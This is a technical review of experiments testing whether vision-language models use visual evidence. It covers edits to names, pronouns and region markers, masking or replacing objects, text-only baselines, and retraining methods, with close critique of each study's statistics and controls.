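Adding or removing a name changes the sentence, and changes unrelated to names can also alter a model's answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using captions with a missing word. In one example, the picture shows women playing soccer on a beach and men playing volleyball. Given "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may fill in "volleyball" because the words "women" and "beach" suggest it.

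They measured how strongly the text favoured a wrong word with

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat w \mid \text{text})}{P(\hat w \mid \text{text}) + P(w_{\text{gold}} \mid \text{text})}$$

where $\hat w$ is the word the model picks without the picture and $w_{\text{gold}}$ is the right word. If the text alone gave "volleyball" a probability of 60% and "soccer" 5%, the score would be 0.92.

Fang and colleagues then looked for rewordings that lowered this score but kept the meaning. In one pair, a girl smells a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her" or "holding in front of her". They collected 100 pairs for each of five models and found that such a rewording can change the word the model fills in. In every pair they kept, the model correctly answered simple questions about the relevant parts of the picture, so its mistake in the caption was not simply a failure to recognize what the picture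 showed.

These 500 pairs show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because Fang and colleagues selected pairs with the properties they wanted. They also point out that rewording changes more than the strength of the text's suggestion. A name test should therefore include a control that changes about as many words in the question without adding a name. If accuracy falls just as much in the control, the name isn't responsible.

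### When naming the subject helps

When a name makes a model recall a fact, that fact hurts if the picture contradicts it but can help if the question asks for it. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open-weight models with nearly 7,000 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They removed every question that any of the models could answer with a blank image.

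The first step was to check whether the model recognised the subject. For a plant, for example, the model had to say "yes" when asked whether the picture showed the right species and "no" for three wrong ones. The model then had to answer a factual question about the subject, such as "What year was this actor born?" If it failed, it was asked again with the same picture and the name in the question, as in "What year was Tom Cruise born?"

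Depending on the model, in 13.0% to 21.3% of the questions about plants and animals, the model recognised the subject but answered correctly only when the question named it. For the other subjects, the range was 14.4% to 21.0%. Among all the questions where the model recognised the subject but answered wrongly, naming the subject fixed 17% to 30% of those about plants and animals and 28% to 36% of the rest. In these cases, the model evidently had the fact stored but failed to use it when only the picture identified the subject.

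Some of these improvements may be luck. Only questions that the model had got wrong received a second version, and any second attempt will turn some wrong answers into right ones. Rewording the same questions without adding a name would show how many answers improve by chance. The test also can't show whether adding a name turns right answers into wrong ones, because questions that the model had already got right didn't receive a named version.

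Even if a model passes the recognition check, naming the moth in the question may still help the model identify it, because saying "yes" to "Is this a pale tussock moth?" is easier than coming up with the name. A separate experiment by Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues partly addresses this problem. When a small classifier predicted that a model would fail to recall a fact it had stored, they asked the model itself to name the subject. GPT-5 then put that name into the question without adding any facts. This contributed to the overall gain in accuracy, but the experiment also gave the model other kinds of help.

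### Gender and pronouns

First names often suggest a person's gender, and so do "he" and "she". When a pronoun replaces a person tag, a model may use the pronoun's gender to work out who the sentence is about. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can match gendered pronouns to people in pictures. Its 690 photos cover 23 occupations, and each person is labelled by perceived gender. The model had to choose between captions such as "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient".

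The photos come in three levels of difficulty:

| People in the photo | Number of photos | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| One | 230 | The person's perceived gender |
| Two of the same perceived gender | 230 | The gender they share |
| Two of different perceived genders | 230 | Which person is the doctor, and that person's gender |

When the two people differed in perceived gender, the models did little better than guessing. The models included six that score how well a caption fits an image and two that write captions. A model that picked pronouns by stereotype would also score about 50% on these photos, because each occupation has equal numbers of masculine-looking and feminine-looking workers.

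Average accuracy alone can't distinguish random guessing from a fixed preference. A model that always chose "his" would get every masculine-looking worker right and every feminine-looking one wrong, for an average of 50%. Hall and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy for the two groups and found substantial gaps. The size and direction of the bias depended on the model and task, and the captioning models were generally less biased than the others.

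These results suggest that replacing [person2] with "she" could help a model of that period less than it would help a human reader, even when only one woman is in view. They are less informative about names, because "Mary" can suggest age or background as well as gender.

Newer benchmarks still include pronoun questions. *FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 open-weight models with up to nine billion parameters on nine kinds of task, one of which includes questions such as "A girl is reading a book. Is she sitting on a chair?" If the picture shows only one person, a model can answer by checking whether anyone is sitting, without linking "she" to "a girl". Other items use a word such as "this" to refer to the whole scene. Success on either kind of item wouldn't show that a model can tell which of two women "she" refers to. Across the nine tasks, showing worked examples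 first brought little benefit to models trained to follow instructions, and sometimes made them worse.

### A separate edit for each effect

None of these studies separates all three effects of a name, but their methods suggest an edit for each:

| Effect of the name | Edit | What a good model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a person | Tell the model which person is Casey and which is Riley, then swap the names in the question | Change its answer if the right answer differs for the two people |
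| Suggests traits | Call the same person "Mary" instead of "Casey" throughout | Keep its answer |
| Calls up stored facts | Replace "this actor" with "Tom Cruise" after checking that the model recognises him | Use the fact if the question asks for it, and otherwise keep its answer |

The first edit works like the contrast pairs of Kim and colleagues, but with names instead of numbers. Both names have to be neutral, and half of the items should start with Casey and half with Riley, so that a preference for one name cancels out. As with numbered tags, there also needs to be a reliable way for the model to match each name to a person.

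In the second edit, the new name must replace the old one everywhere, or the test would measure word matching as well as traits.

The third edit needs particular care with VCR because its pictures come from films. If a model links an actor's name to the plot, it might correctly explain why someone is pointing without inferring the reason from the picture. Invented names avoid this problem, though a model might still recognise the film.

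## Altering marks and objects in the image itself

Most current vision-language models have no token like [person2] with a person's visual features attached. To ask about one person or place in a picture, researchers usually draw a marker on it, such as a dot, box, number or letter, and mention the marker in the question. Editing the marker is therefore the closest equivalent to editing a person tag. Researchers can also alter the evidence itself by hiding or replacing the object the question is about.

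### Sixteen ways to mark the same point

*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a marker's appearance matters, using two tasks. In the relative depth task, the model says which of two marked points in a picture is closer to the camera. In the matching points task, one picture has a marked reference point, and the model picks which of the marked points in a second picture is on the same part of the same kind of object.

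Both tasks come from BLINK, a test of basic visual perception with only about 100 items per task. Its markers vary arbitrarily in color and label position. Feng and colleagues built a larger set, VPBench, with 35,088 marked images, made by drawing a little over 2,000 items in 17 styles each. The default style is a small red circle with its label above. The 16 alternatives change the marker's color, shape or size, or the label's look or position. None of these edits changes the right answer.

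The nine models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3-4B and InternVL3-8B, all from 2025 or earlier. Changing the marker changed accuracy on the same items by up to 21 points. In the depth task, size and label position generally mattered more than color or shape. In the matching task, smaller label text lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by more than ten points and moved it from third place to sixth. No marker style was best or worst for every model.

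The changes in ranking are less impressive than the changes in accuracy. To show that someone could manipulate a leaderboard, Feng and colleagues looked for marker styles that would push InternVL3-8B down or up on BLINK's depth task. Their percentages fit a set of 85 questions, so the table gives right answers out of 85:

| Model | Default marker | Square marker | Larger label |
|---|---|---|---|
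| Llama 4 Scout | 76 | 77 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 65 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 72 | 65 |
| InternVL3-8B | 65 | 54 | 66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 66 | 61 |

With the larger label, InternVL3-8B overtook the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only because it got one more answer right and Gemini got one fewer, which could easily be luck. The square marker is better evidence, because with it InternVL3-8B got 11 fewer answers right and Gemini got six more.

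### Comparing two markers on the same questions

Feng and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to separate the effect of a marker from the luck of which items are in the test. It starts by drawing $N$ items at random from the $N$ in the dataset, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. The next step is to calculate accuracy on this draw with the default marker $m_0$ and with an alternative $m_j$, and subtract:

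$$\Delta \text{acc}_j^s = \text{acc}_{m_0}^s - \text{acc}_{m_j}^s$$

Here $s$ is the number of the draw. After many draws, the marker's effect counts as significant if the middle 95% of these values doesn't include zero.

A made-up example shows why it helps to use the same items for both markers. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right with red markers and 720 with blue ones. If each color had been tested on different questions, the three-point gap could well be chance. But if the questions were the same, with 50 right only with red, 20 right only with blue, and the other 930 having the same result both times, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the color almost certainly mattered.

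Every model had at least one marker style that made a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each model went through 16 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a model unaffected by markers would still have a 56% chance of at least one false positive. Falls of ten points or more on a set this large are not false positives, but some of the small ones may be.

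The study also defines a ratio that is meant to compare the effect of markers with the effect of drawing a new test set:

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}_j\left[\operatorname{Var}(\Delta \text{acc}_j^s)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{acc}_{m_0}^s)}$$

Feng and colleagues take an $R$ of 1 or more to mean that changing the marker disturbs accuracy at least as much as resampling the items. But the numerator measures how much the difference in accuracy varies from draw to draw, not how big it is, and depends mainly on how many answers switch between right and wrong. In the example above, $R$ is only about 0.37, although the color clearly mattered. If 100 questions were answered correctly only with red and another 100 only with blue, accuracy wouldn't change, yet $R$ would be about 1.07. A high $R$ therefore shows that many answers changed, like a large $b + c$ in McNemar's test, and the bootstrap interval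 is the better guide to whether accuracy changed.

### Why fragility isn't a language shortcut

Changing the marker style leaves the question's wording unchanged. A model that answered from the text alone would give the same answers with all 16 styles and would look perfectly robust. So when accuracy changes by 20 points between styles, the model must be using the image, even if it uses it badly. It may fail to read a small label, or a large marker may cover the part of the image needed to answer. Feng and colleagues suggest that some models have learned to look for red circles in particular.

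Even differences that people can barely see had some effect. Changing the JPEG compression level reordered the models on BLINK's depth task, but caused only one swap in the ranking on MME, a more general test. However, several models were only one answer apart on BLINK, so small changes in their answers can reorder them.

This fragility would complicate repeating the VCR experiments on a current model with numbers drawn on the people. Two precautions would be to first ask the model what each numbered person is wearing and to repeat the test with several marker styles.

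Editing markers can also change the right answer. In the depth task, swapping the labels A and B reverses it, so a model that always chose A would get one of the two versions right in each pair. The 16 styles in VPBench keep the labels on their original points, so they can't be used to detect this preference.

### When a model can do without the label

A model may also ignore a label it is able to use. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, showed this with labels for whole inputs instead of regions. They gave 11 open models a picture with an unrelated caption and asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. Many models receive special tokens that mark where the image begins and ends, and the word "caption" marked the text.

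In tests of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3-14B, they then removed or swapped these labels, with the swap giving the picture the caption's label and the caption the picture's. They scored each model by the share of its usable answers that came from the requested source, minus the share that came from the other one. A model that relied entirely on labels would score about zero without them and below zero after a swap. All three models scored lower after both edits but stayed well above zero. The models still described the picture when asked about it, but their accuracy on the caption fell to about chance.

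The models could use labels when they had no other cue. When Hua and colleagues gave the two sources invented names such as "Dax" and "Wug", Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B retrieved the right source almost every time. So if swapping a label has little effect, the model may be unable to read the label or may have better evidence, as with Li and colleagues' random person tags.

### Removing a mark without telling the model

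In *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the models place the markers themselves. To count the apples in a photo, a model lists coordinates. A simple program draws a numbered tag at each point and returns the picture. The model can then add more tags or give its answer.

The study covers nine models, but one experiment used only four. After the model's first round of tagging, the program secretly removed one correctly placed tag, or added one to an object that the model had missed. It then renumbered the tags to leave no gap. The picture now disagreed with the coordinates the model had written, so its answer could show which of the two it followed. These are the results for removed tags, in per cent:

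| Model | Images | Answer matches visible tags | Answer matches model's own list instead | Model restored the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | dots | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| | photos | 98 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots | 91 | 1 | 81 |
| | photos | 82 | 3 | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini | dots | 84 | 7 | 47 |
| | photos | 76 | 15 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | dots | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| | photos | 79 | 3 | 70 |

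The answers nearly always matched the visible tags. Jia and colleagues conclude that models that can point accurately read their answers off the tags.

But the models could have taken the count from text without using the tags in the picture. Each time the program returns a picture, it also returns a message listing the tags it drew, and in this experiment the message matched the altered picture. Leaving the numbers out of the message would show whether the models relied on it.

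Restored tags are better evidence of looking. The message can reveal that a tag is missing, but not which apple has lost it. A model that put the tag back in the right place must have found the bare apple. (Starting over from scratch also counted as restoring the tag, and a model could do that without finding the apple.)

Once a model has restored the missing tag, its answer no longer shows whether it relied on the visible tags or on the number it first wrote down, because the two numbers match again. Only trials in which the model doesn't restore the tag can distinguish these. Qwen3-VL-8B left the tag missing in 85% of the photo trials and still gave the number of visible tags almost every time, so it accepted the tags as the count without checking them against the objects.

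GPT-5 mini may have noticed the missing tags but failed to place them accurately, which would also explain its low repair rate. In ordinary tagging, it accurately tagged only about 21 of every 100 objects. The trials with an added tag are also hard to interpret because the model was right to accept the tag, which was on a real object it had overlooked.

Jia and colleagues also ran a control that would improve many other studies of edits. They had models count the same arrays of dots twice without any change, and again with the picture turned upside down. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same count 65.4% of the time when nothing had changed and 55.9% of the time after the rotation, so the rotation added about ten points of disagreement to the 35 already there. For Qwen3-VL-8B, agreement fell from 64.7% to 30.1%, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash it stayed at 86.8%.

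All of these are small or relatively cheap models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Hiding or replacing the object

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, left the question alone and altered the object it was about. Their main test was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a certain object, such as a baseball glove. They took questions whose right answer was "yes" and used software to find and outline the object. In one version they blacked out only the object's pixels, and in another the whole rectangle around it. In a third, an image editor replaced the object with something unrelated, and they checked the results by hand. The table shows how often each model said "yes", in per cent:

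| Model | Original | Object's pixels masked | Rectangle masked | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | not tested |

When the object's pixels were blacked out, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" in 90% of cases, but the black shape kept the object's exact outline. A glove-shaped black area at the end of a baseball player's arm is good evidence of a glove, and many people would probably answer "yes" too. When a rectangle hid the outline, the figure fell to 74%. Even then, the player, the bat and the field make a glove likely, and the question leaves unclear whether a hidden object counts.

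The result also depends on the questions. On MME, the same two masks lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's "yes" rate from 83% to 59% and 28%.

Replacing the object is a much clearer test because it changes the right answer. The glove is gone, something else is in plain view, and the right answer is now "no". Qwen3-VL-32B still said "yes" for 35% of the 117 pictures. With so few pictures, the margin of error is about nine points, which is too large to rank the models that scored between 27% and 37%.

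On Kim and colleagues' consistency score, which requires both answers in a pair to be right, Qwen3-VL-32B would get roughly 61% to 65%.

The scene around the missing object, not the question alone, must account for most of the 35%. When Lan and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B a completely black picture, it said "no" to every question. In ordinary pictures without the object, it said "yes" only 3% of the time. (Both figures come from a version that also allowed the answer "unknown".) The model has presumably learned that gloves go with baseball players, and it gives that more weight than what is in the player's hand. This shortcut depends on the picture as well as the words, so a text-only baseline would miss it.

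Lan and colleagues also blacked out three quarters of each picture and concluded that accuracy fell surprisingly little. In the version with "unknown", Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. But this overall figure understates the loss on questions whose answer was "yes", where accuracy fell from 94% to 67%. The model remained almost perfect on questions whose answer was "no", which make up half of POPE and are easy to get right when most of the picture is hidden.

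### How firmly the model says yes

A "yes" rate treats a confident "yes" and a near tie as the same. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured the margin between the two answers:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A margin of zero means that the model finds both answers equally likely, and a positive margin favors "yes". Raising $e$ to the power of the margin turns it into odds:

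| Picture | Average margin | Odds of "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 |
| Object's pixels masked | 2.20 | 9 to 1 |
| Rectangle masked | 1.14 | 3 to 1 |
| Object replaced | 1.05 | 3 to 1 |
| Completely black | −0.14 | about even |

Masking the object's pixels cut the odds of "yes" by a factor of more than ten, although "yes" usually remained the more likely answer. The margin for "yes" fell in 86% of the pictures. So the pixels affected the model, but counting only changed answers would miss most of that effect. The margin doesn't show whether the remaining support for "yes" came from the black outline or from the rest of the scene.

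These margins probably come from LLaVA-1.5-7B rather than Qwen3-VL-32B. The paper's table doesn't name the model, but the median margin with the object replaced was 0.94, so the model favored "yes" for more than half of those pictures. Of the six models tested this way, only LLaVA-1.5-7B clearly did so. It dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current models.

Forcing the models to choose between "yes" and "no" may also exaggerate how much they stick to their answers. When "unknown" was also an option and the pictures were three-quarters noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%. When three quarters of the picture was blacked out instead, the rates were only 5% and 9%. Most of the other models hardly ever chose "unknown" in either case.

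### Cues in the wording of the questions

Masking an object shows how much a model gets from the rest of the picture. To find out what it gets from the question, researchers can replace the whole picture with a blank one, much like a text-only baseline. Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this in *CHIMERA* with 15 open models, including Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and Gemma 3 in several sizes. The test has 1,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, each with four-option questions on recognizing its parts, relations between them, background knowledge and reasoning.

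Chi and colleagues used the recognition questions for the blank-image test, because general knowledge should help least with these. The models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers put the effect of cues in the wording at about 15%, which is probably the average gain over guessing. They also found that larger models relied on these cues slightly less.

One question asks which color stands for the channel ITV4 in a graph. Without the graph, Llama 3.2 90B correctly chose teal, reasoning that ITV4 would probably have a color distinct from the other channels. A single correct answer to a four-option question could be luck, but the average over all the questions is stronger evidence. That average is also notable because Chi and colleagues had tried to discard every diagram whose questions an AI model could answer without the picture. Removing the cues that one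 model uses doesn't remove every cue, as with VCR's answer options, which BERT could barely exploit but RoBERTa could.

Two other comparisons in the study are less convincing. Chi and colleagues redrew each diagram as a plain network of labeled boxes and arrows with the same content. The models did about two points worse on the redrawn version, although it should have been easier to read. Chi and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorized the originals. But four people checked a sample of the diagrams and found that the information behind the redrawn version was incomplete or wrong in 14% to 29% of cases. Missing information alone could explain a loss of two points.

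The models also scored 80.6% on recognition questions but about 86% on the three kinds of question that sound harder. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to recalled knowledge. But recognition questions were also the hardest, by about two points, when the models received all the information as text. At least a third of the gap may therefore come from the questions themselves rather than from how the models read diagrams.

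### Answers that survive every edit

If a model guesses from the question alone, no edit to the picture will change its answer. So an answer that stays the same after someone crops the picture or changes its brightness doesn't necessarily come from the picture. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (Zheng and Kurban, 2026) examines a method that uses this kind of stability to choose between a model's answers.

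The model first answers the question eight times, reasoning step by step. It then gives four short answers, without reasoning, for each of six slightly altered pictures. Every candidate answer $c$ gets a score:

$$g(c) = \text{votes}(c) + \lambda \sum_{m=1}^{6} w_m\,\rho_m(c)$$

The votes are the number of long answers that gave $c$, and $\rho_m(c)$ is the share of short answers for altered picture $m$ that gave it. The weights $w_m$ and $\lambda$ set how much the altered pictures count, and $\lambda$ was 2 in the main tests. The method selects the candidate with the highest score.

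The obvious comparison is with a majority vote among the eight long answers. But the method differs from that vote in two ways, because it adds short answers as well as altered pictures. Zheng and Kurban therefore added a control with the same eight long answers and 24 short ones, all based on the original picture. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent:

| Test | Long answers only | Plus short answers, altered pictures | Plus short answers, original picture |
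|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in photos) | 54.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| MATH-Vision (math problems) | 25.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| MMMU (expert knowledge) | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| ViLP (picture contradicts the likely guess) | 53.2 | 52.3 | 53.7 |

The method's apparent gain on TextVQA was 31.8 points, but the control gained slightly more. The improvement came from letting the model answer briefly, and the altered pictures added nothing. The control did at least as well on ViLP too, where a method that favors answers based on the picture should have helped most.

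Zheng and Kurban also measured how much more often the model repeated its answer after a harmless edit than after a crop meant to remove the evidence. The gap was about 48 points on TextVQA and 45 on ViLP, so the answers there clearly depended on the picture. On MMMU it was only seven points, perhaps because the crops often missed the important part of the picture. The pictures still seem to have mattered on MMMU, since the method's score fell from 50.2% to 23.3% in an earlier run that replaced the altered pictures with blank ones.

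The fall is that large partly because of the scoring rule. If every altered picture has a weight of 1, unanimous short answers get 12 points and unanimous long answers get 8. Bad answers from blank pictures can therefore outscore good ones from the original. This would explain why the method's TextVQA score fell to 7.9% with blank pictures, even though the long answers alone scored 55.0% in the same run.

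Zheng and Kurban call consistency under harmless edits "at best a partial diagnostic of visual dependence". They tested only two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and their negative result is about choosing between answers. Still, the problem they found applies to any test that uses only harmless edits, including the one with 16 marker styles.

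## Retraining on masked or altered text

When a model does badly on an altered test, an obvious remedy is to train it on items altered in the same way. Ye and Kovashka tried this with B2T2, and the results are more useful as evidence about the tests than as a remedy. The table shows accuracy on Q→A, in per cent, after each kind of training:

| Training data for B2T2 | Original set | Rule-Singular | Rule-Plural | AdvTop-1 |
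|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 68.5 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 37.0 |
| With rule-altered items | 67.0 | 78.8 | 69.9 | 31.6 |
| With AdvTop-1 items | 64.4 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 81.4 |

### Scores that are too good

Training on rule-altered items raised B2T2's score on Rule-Singular from 63.3% to 78.8%. The ordinary B2T2 had scored only 69.9% on the same questions in their original wording, and the rule, if anything, makes the items harder. If training had only stopped B2T2 from matching tags, its score should have risen to about 69.9% at most. The retrained model also got about 400 more questions wrong on the original set, so the gain doesn't reflect a general improvement.

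The extra nine points therefore almost certainly came from the missing tag in the edited correct option. B2T2 scores each option separately, so it can't compare them to find the one without the tag, but it can learn that an option with a pronoun is more likely to be correct than one with the question's tag. That rule is misleading on ordinary VCR items, which would explain the drop on the original set.

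Training on AdvTop-1 items had a more extreme effect. Accuracy rose 44 points on that set and fell four on the original one. Because the search used the correct answers to place the masks, a model trained on enough of these items can learn which kinds of gap go with which kind of option. This training didn't help with the other edits, and the model lost six points on Rule-Singular and eight on Rule-Plural. The model trained on rule-altered items fell to 31.6% on AdvTop-1, not far above guessing.

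Ye and Kovashka argue that their altered sets expose shortcuts and not just a distribution shift, a difference between test and training inputs that can lower accuracy by itself. The retraining results weaken this argument. If a model can learn to find the right option from the edits, the altered items must differ systematically from ordinary ones, and that difference may explain some of B2T2's original drop in accuracy on Rule-Singular.

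*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) offers a way to interpret such results. The method briefly trains an existing model on data like that in a difficult test, then measures it on both the original test and the difficult one. If the model now does well on both, its original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails the difficult test, the model has a deeper weakness. If its score on the original test falls, the two datasets conflict, for example because one contains a clue to the answer that the other lacks.

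B2T2 fits the last description. But a lower score on the original test is weak evidence of a giveaway by itself, because the drop can have other causes. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained models that judged statements about tables on 100 to 300 altered examples. Those models also improved on altered examples and got worse on the original tests. The stronger evidence for B2T2 is that it did better on the altered questions than on the originals.

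### Masking fewer words as training goes on

Ye and Kovashka had more success masking random words in the answers during training. The positions of the masks don't depend on which option is right, so they can't reveal it. The masking is meant to make the model use the whole answer, since any word may be missing.

Masking too many words deprives the model of information it needs, so they started with heavy masking and gradually reduced it, which they call curriculum masking:

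$$\text{masking ratio} = \text{initial ratio} \times e^{-(\text{decay rate} \times \text{training steps})}$$

Their best version started with a masking ratio of 0.30 and a decay rate of 0.00005. The ratio falls to $0.30 \times e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.18, after 10,000 steps, and to $0.30 \times e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.025, after the full 50,000. For answers of average length, this masks about two words per answer at the start and about one word in every five answers by the end.

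These are the Q→A results in per cent, with TAB-VCR, which had no masked training, for comparison:

| Model and masking | Original set | Rule-Singular | Rule-Plural | AdvTop-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2T2, none | 68.5 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 37.0 |
| B2T2, fixed 5% | 69.3 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 48.8 |
| B2T2, fixed 10% | 68.7 | 62.8 | 64.7 | 50.1 |
| B2T2, fixed 15% | 68.2 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 50.6 |
| B2T2, fixed 30% | 64.1 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
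| B2T2, from 30%, decay 0.0001 | 69.6 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 51.7 |
| B2T2, from 30%, decay 0.00005 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 54.5 |
| TAB-VCR, none | 69.9 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 54.9 |

The best curriculum model beat the baseline and every fixed masking rate on all four sets. Among the altered sets, raising the fixed rate helped only on AdvTop-1, and only up to 15%. On both rule-based sets, accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose from 5% to 30%. Ye and Kovashka, however, say that heavier masking helps on the altered sets and hurts on the original one.

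The timing of the masks seems to matter as well as their number. The best schedule masks about 11% of words on average over the whole run, yet it beat fixed 10% masking by between one and four points on every set. The faster schedule averages about 6%, and its advantage over fixed 5% masking is less clear, since it scored 1.3 points lower on Rule-Plural. A fixed rate followed by ordinary training might work as well as a gradual decline, but Ye and Kovashka didn't test this. They also chose the best of four schedules using the same validation questions on which they report results, which slightly favors the curriculum.

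Most of the reliance on tags that the rule exposed seems to have remained after retraining. The model's score on Rule-Singular rose by 2.6 points, but its score on the original set also rose by 1.4. If it gained the same 1.4 points on the original wording of the Rule-Singular items, its drop after the edit would be 5.4 points instead of 6.6. On the plural set, the same estimate gives a drop of 2.2 points instead of 2.3. For rationales, the gain was smaller on Rule-Singular (1.7 points) than on the original set (2.1).

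TAB-VCR scored almost the same as the curriculum model on all four sets without masked training. The more impressive-looking jump on AdvTop-1, from 37.0% to 54.5%, may therefore have come mainly from masked training making the model less like the copy of B2T2 that the search targeted. A new search against the curriculum model would show how much of the gain is real.

### What the attention measurements add

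Ye and Kovashka also looked for direct evidence that the curriculum model used more of the text. Models like B2T2 process text in layers, and in each layer every token assigns attention weights to the other tokens. Entropy measures how evenly a token spreads these weights:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the share of attention that goes to token $j$. In the last two of the 12 layers, entropy was about 5% higher in the curriculum model than in the baseline. Ye and Kovashka conclude that the model "pays attention to broader evidence".

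The attention entropy results add very little. Entropy rose in seven layers and fell in five, with an average change of about 1%. Ye and Kovashka say that the last two layers mostly gather information into special marker tokens, and that the layer before them, where entropy fell by 1%, may be the last one with interpretable reasoning. A model could also spread its attention more evenly by giving more weight to full stops.

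They also show results for the question "What would [1] do if [2] turned around?" The baseline links "turned" to "would", while the curriculum model links it to "walk away" in the answer. The second link makes more sense, but this is only one example.

### Training on the person tags themselves

Kim and colleagues built their training method, PINT, around person tags. It adds two tasks to VILLA's ordinary VCR training and shifts weight from the new tasks to VCR as training proceeds.

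One task is to detect a wrong person tag. The model receives a picture, a question, the correct answer and sometimes the rationale, then decides whether the text fits the picture. In each training pass, a program changes a person tag in half of the items to that of someone else in the picture, so the right response becomes "no".

In the other task, the model has to restore hidden person tags and words using the picture and the remaining text. The program hides each person tag with a probability of 50%, along with some ordinary words.

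A model could do part of both tasks by matching text. If a tag appears in both the question and the answer and the program hides only one copy, the model can restore it from the other. A swapped tag is also easy to spot if the answer still contains the original. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they swapped tags in the question, and in another that they also changed the answer and rationale, so it is unclear how often a model could spot swaps this way.

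On VCR-CS, the pairs of questions about different people, consistency rose from 20.39% with VILLA to 25.66% with PINT. That is a gain of only eight pairs, which could be luck. For example, if PINT got 20 pairs right that VILLA missed and missed 12 that VILLA got right, McNemar's test would give a $z$ of only 1.4. PINT changed its answer when the person changed in 67 pairs, barely more than VILLA's 65, but it chose the right answers more often when it did.

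The variants of PINT suggest that restoring tags helped more than detecting wrong ones. When Kim and colleagues replaced the restoring task with ordinary word masking, consistency fell to 18.42%. When they replaced the detection task with ordinary picture-text matching, it fell only to 24.34%. (The paper's table mislabels this variant, but the description makes clear which one it is.) This is mildly reassuring, because the detection task is the one that resembles VCR-CS, and a gain from it could have come from practising the test. But the two variants differ by only nine pairs.

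PINT's accuracy on ordinary VCR answers was 73.97%, slightly below VILLA's 74.84%. Kim and colleagues suspect that PINT had given up some of the shortcuts that VILLA used. Their control experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that adding any two tasks may detract from VCR training. A version of VILLA with ordinary matching and masking tasks, neither focused on people, fell further, to 73.72%, and its consistency on VCR-CS didn't improve.

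Kim and colleagues tested PINT on VCR-CS and ordinary VCR, but not on pronouns, names or the rule-based sets, so their results can't show whether training with swapped tags helps with other kinds of edits.

### Training on changes to the picture

Some methods from 2026 alter the visual evidence during training and leave the text unchanged. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on pairs of pictures in which an edit makes a different option correct. They used distillation, in which a student model is trained to match a teacher model's word probabilities. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student whose input also included a hint about the answer.

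The student had to match the teacher's probabilities for each picture and also the change between the two:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{word} \mid I, q) - \log p(\text{word} \mid I', q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $I$ is the original picture and $I'$ is the edited one. If the wording of the question makes "red" twice as likely for both pictures, that factor cancels in $\Delta$. The extra training signal therefore depends on how the model responds to the picture rather than on what it would guess from the question alone.

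These are the results on 594 new pairs, in per cent:

| Training | Original picture right | Edited picture right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.95 | 79.46 | 47.64 |
| Original pictures only | 74.75 | 79.97 | 60.61 |
| Both pictures, without matching the change | 72.69 | 81.33 | 59.12 |
| Both pictures, matching the change | 78.11 | 82.83 | 65.82 |

The share of pairs with both answers right rose by 18 percentage points, but 13 of those came from distillation on the original pictures alone. Adding the edited pictures helped only when the student also had to match the change.

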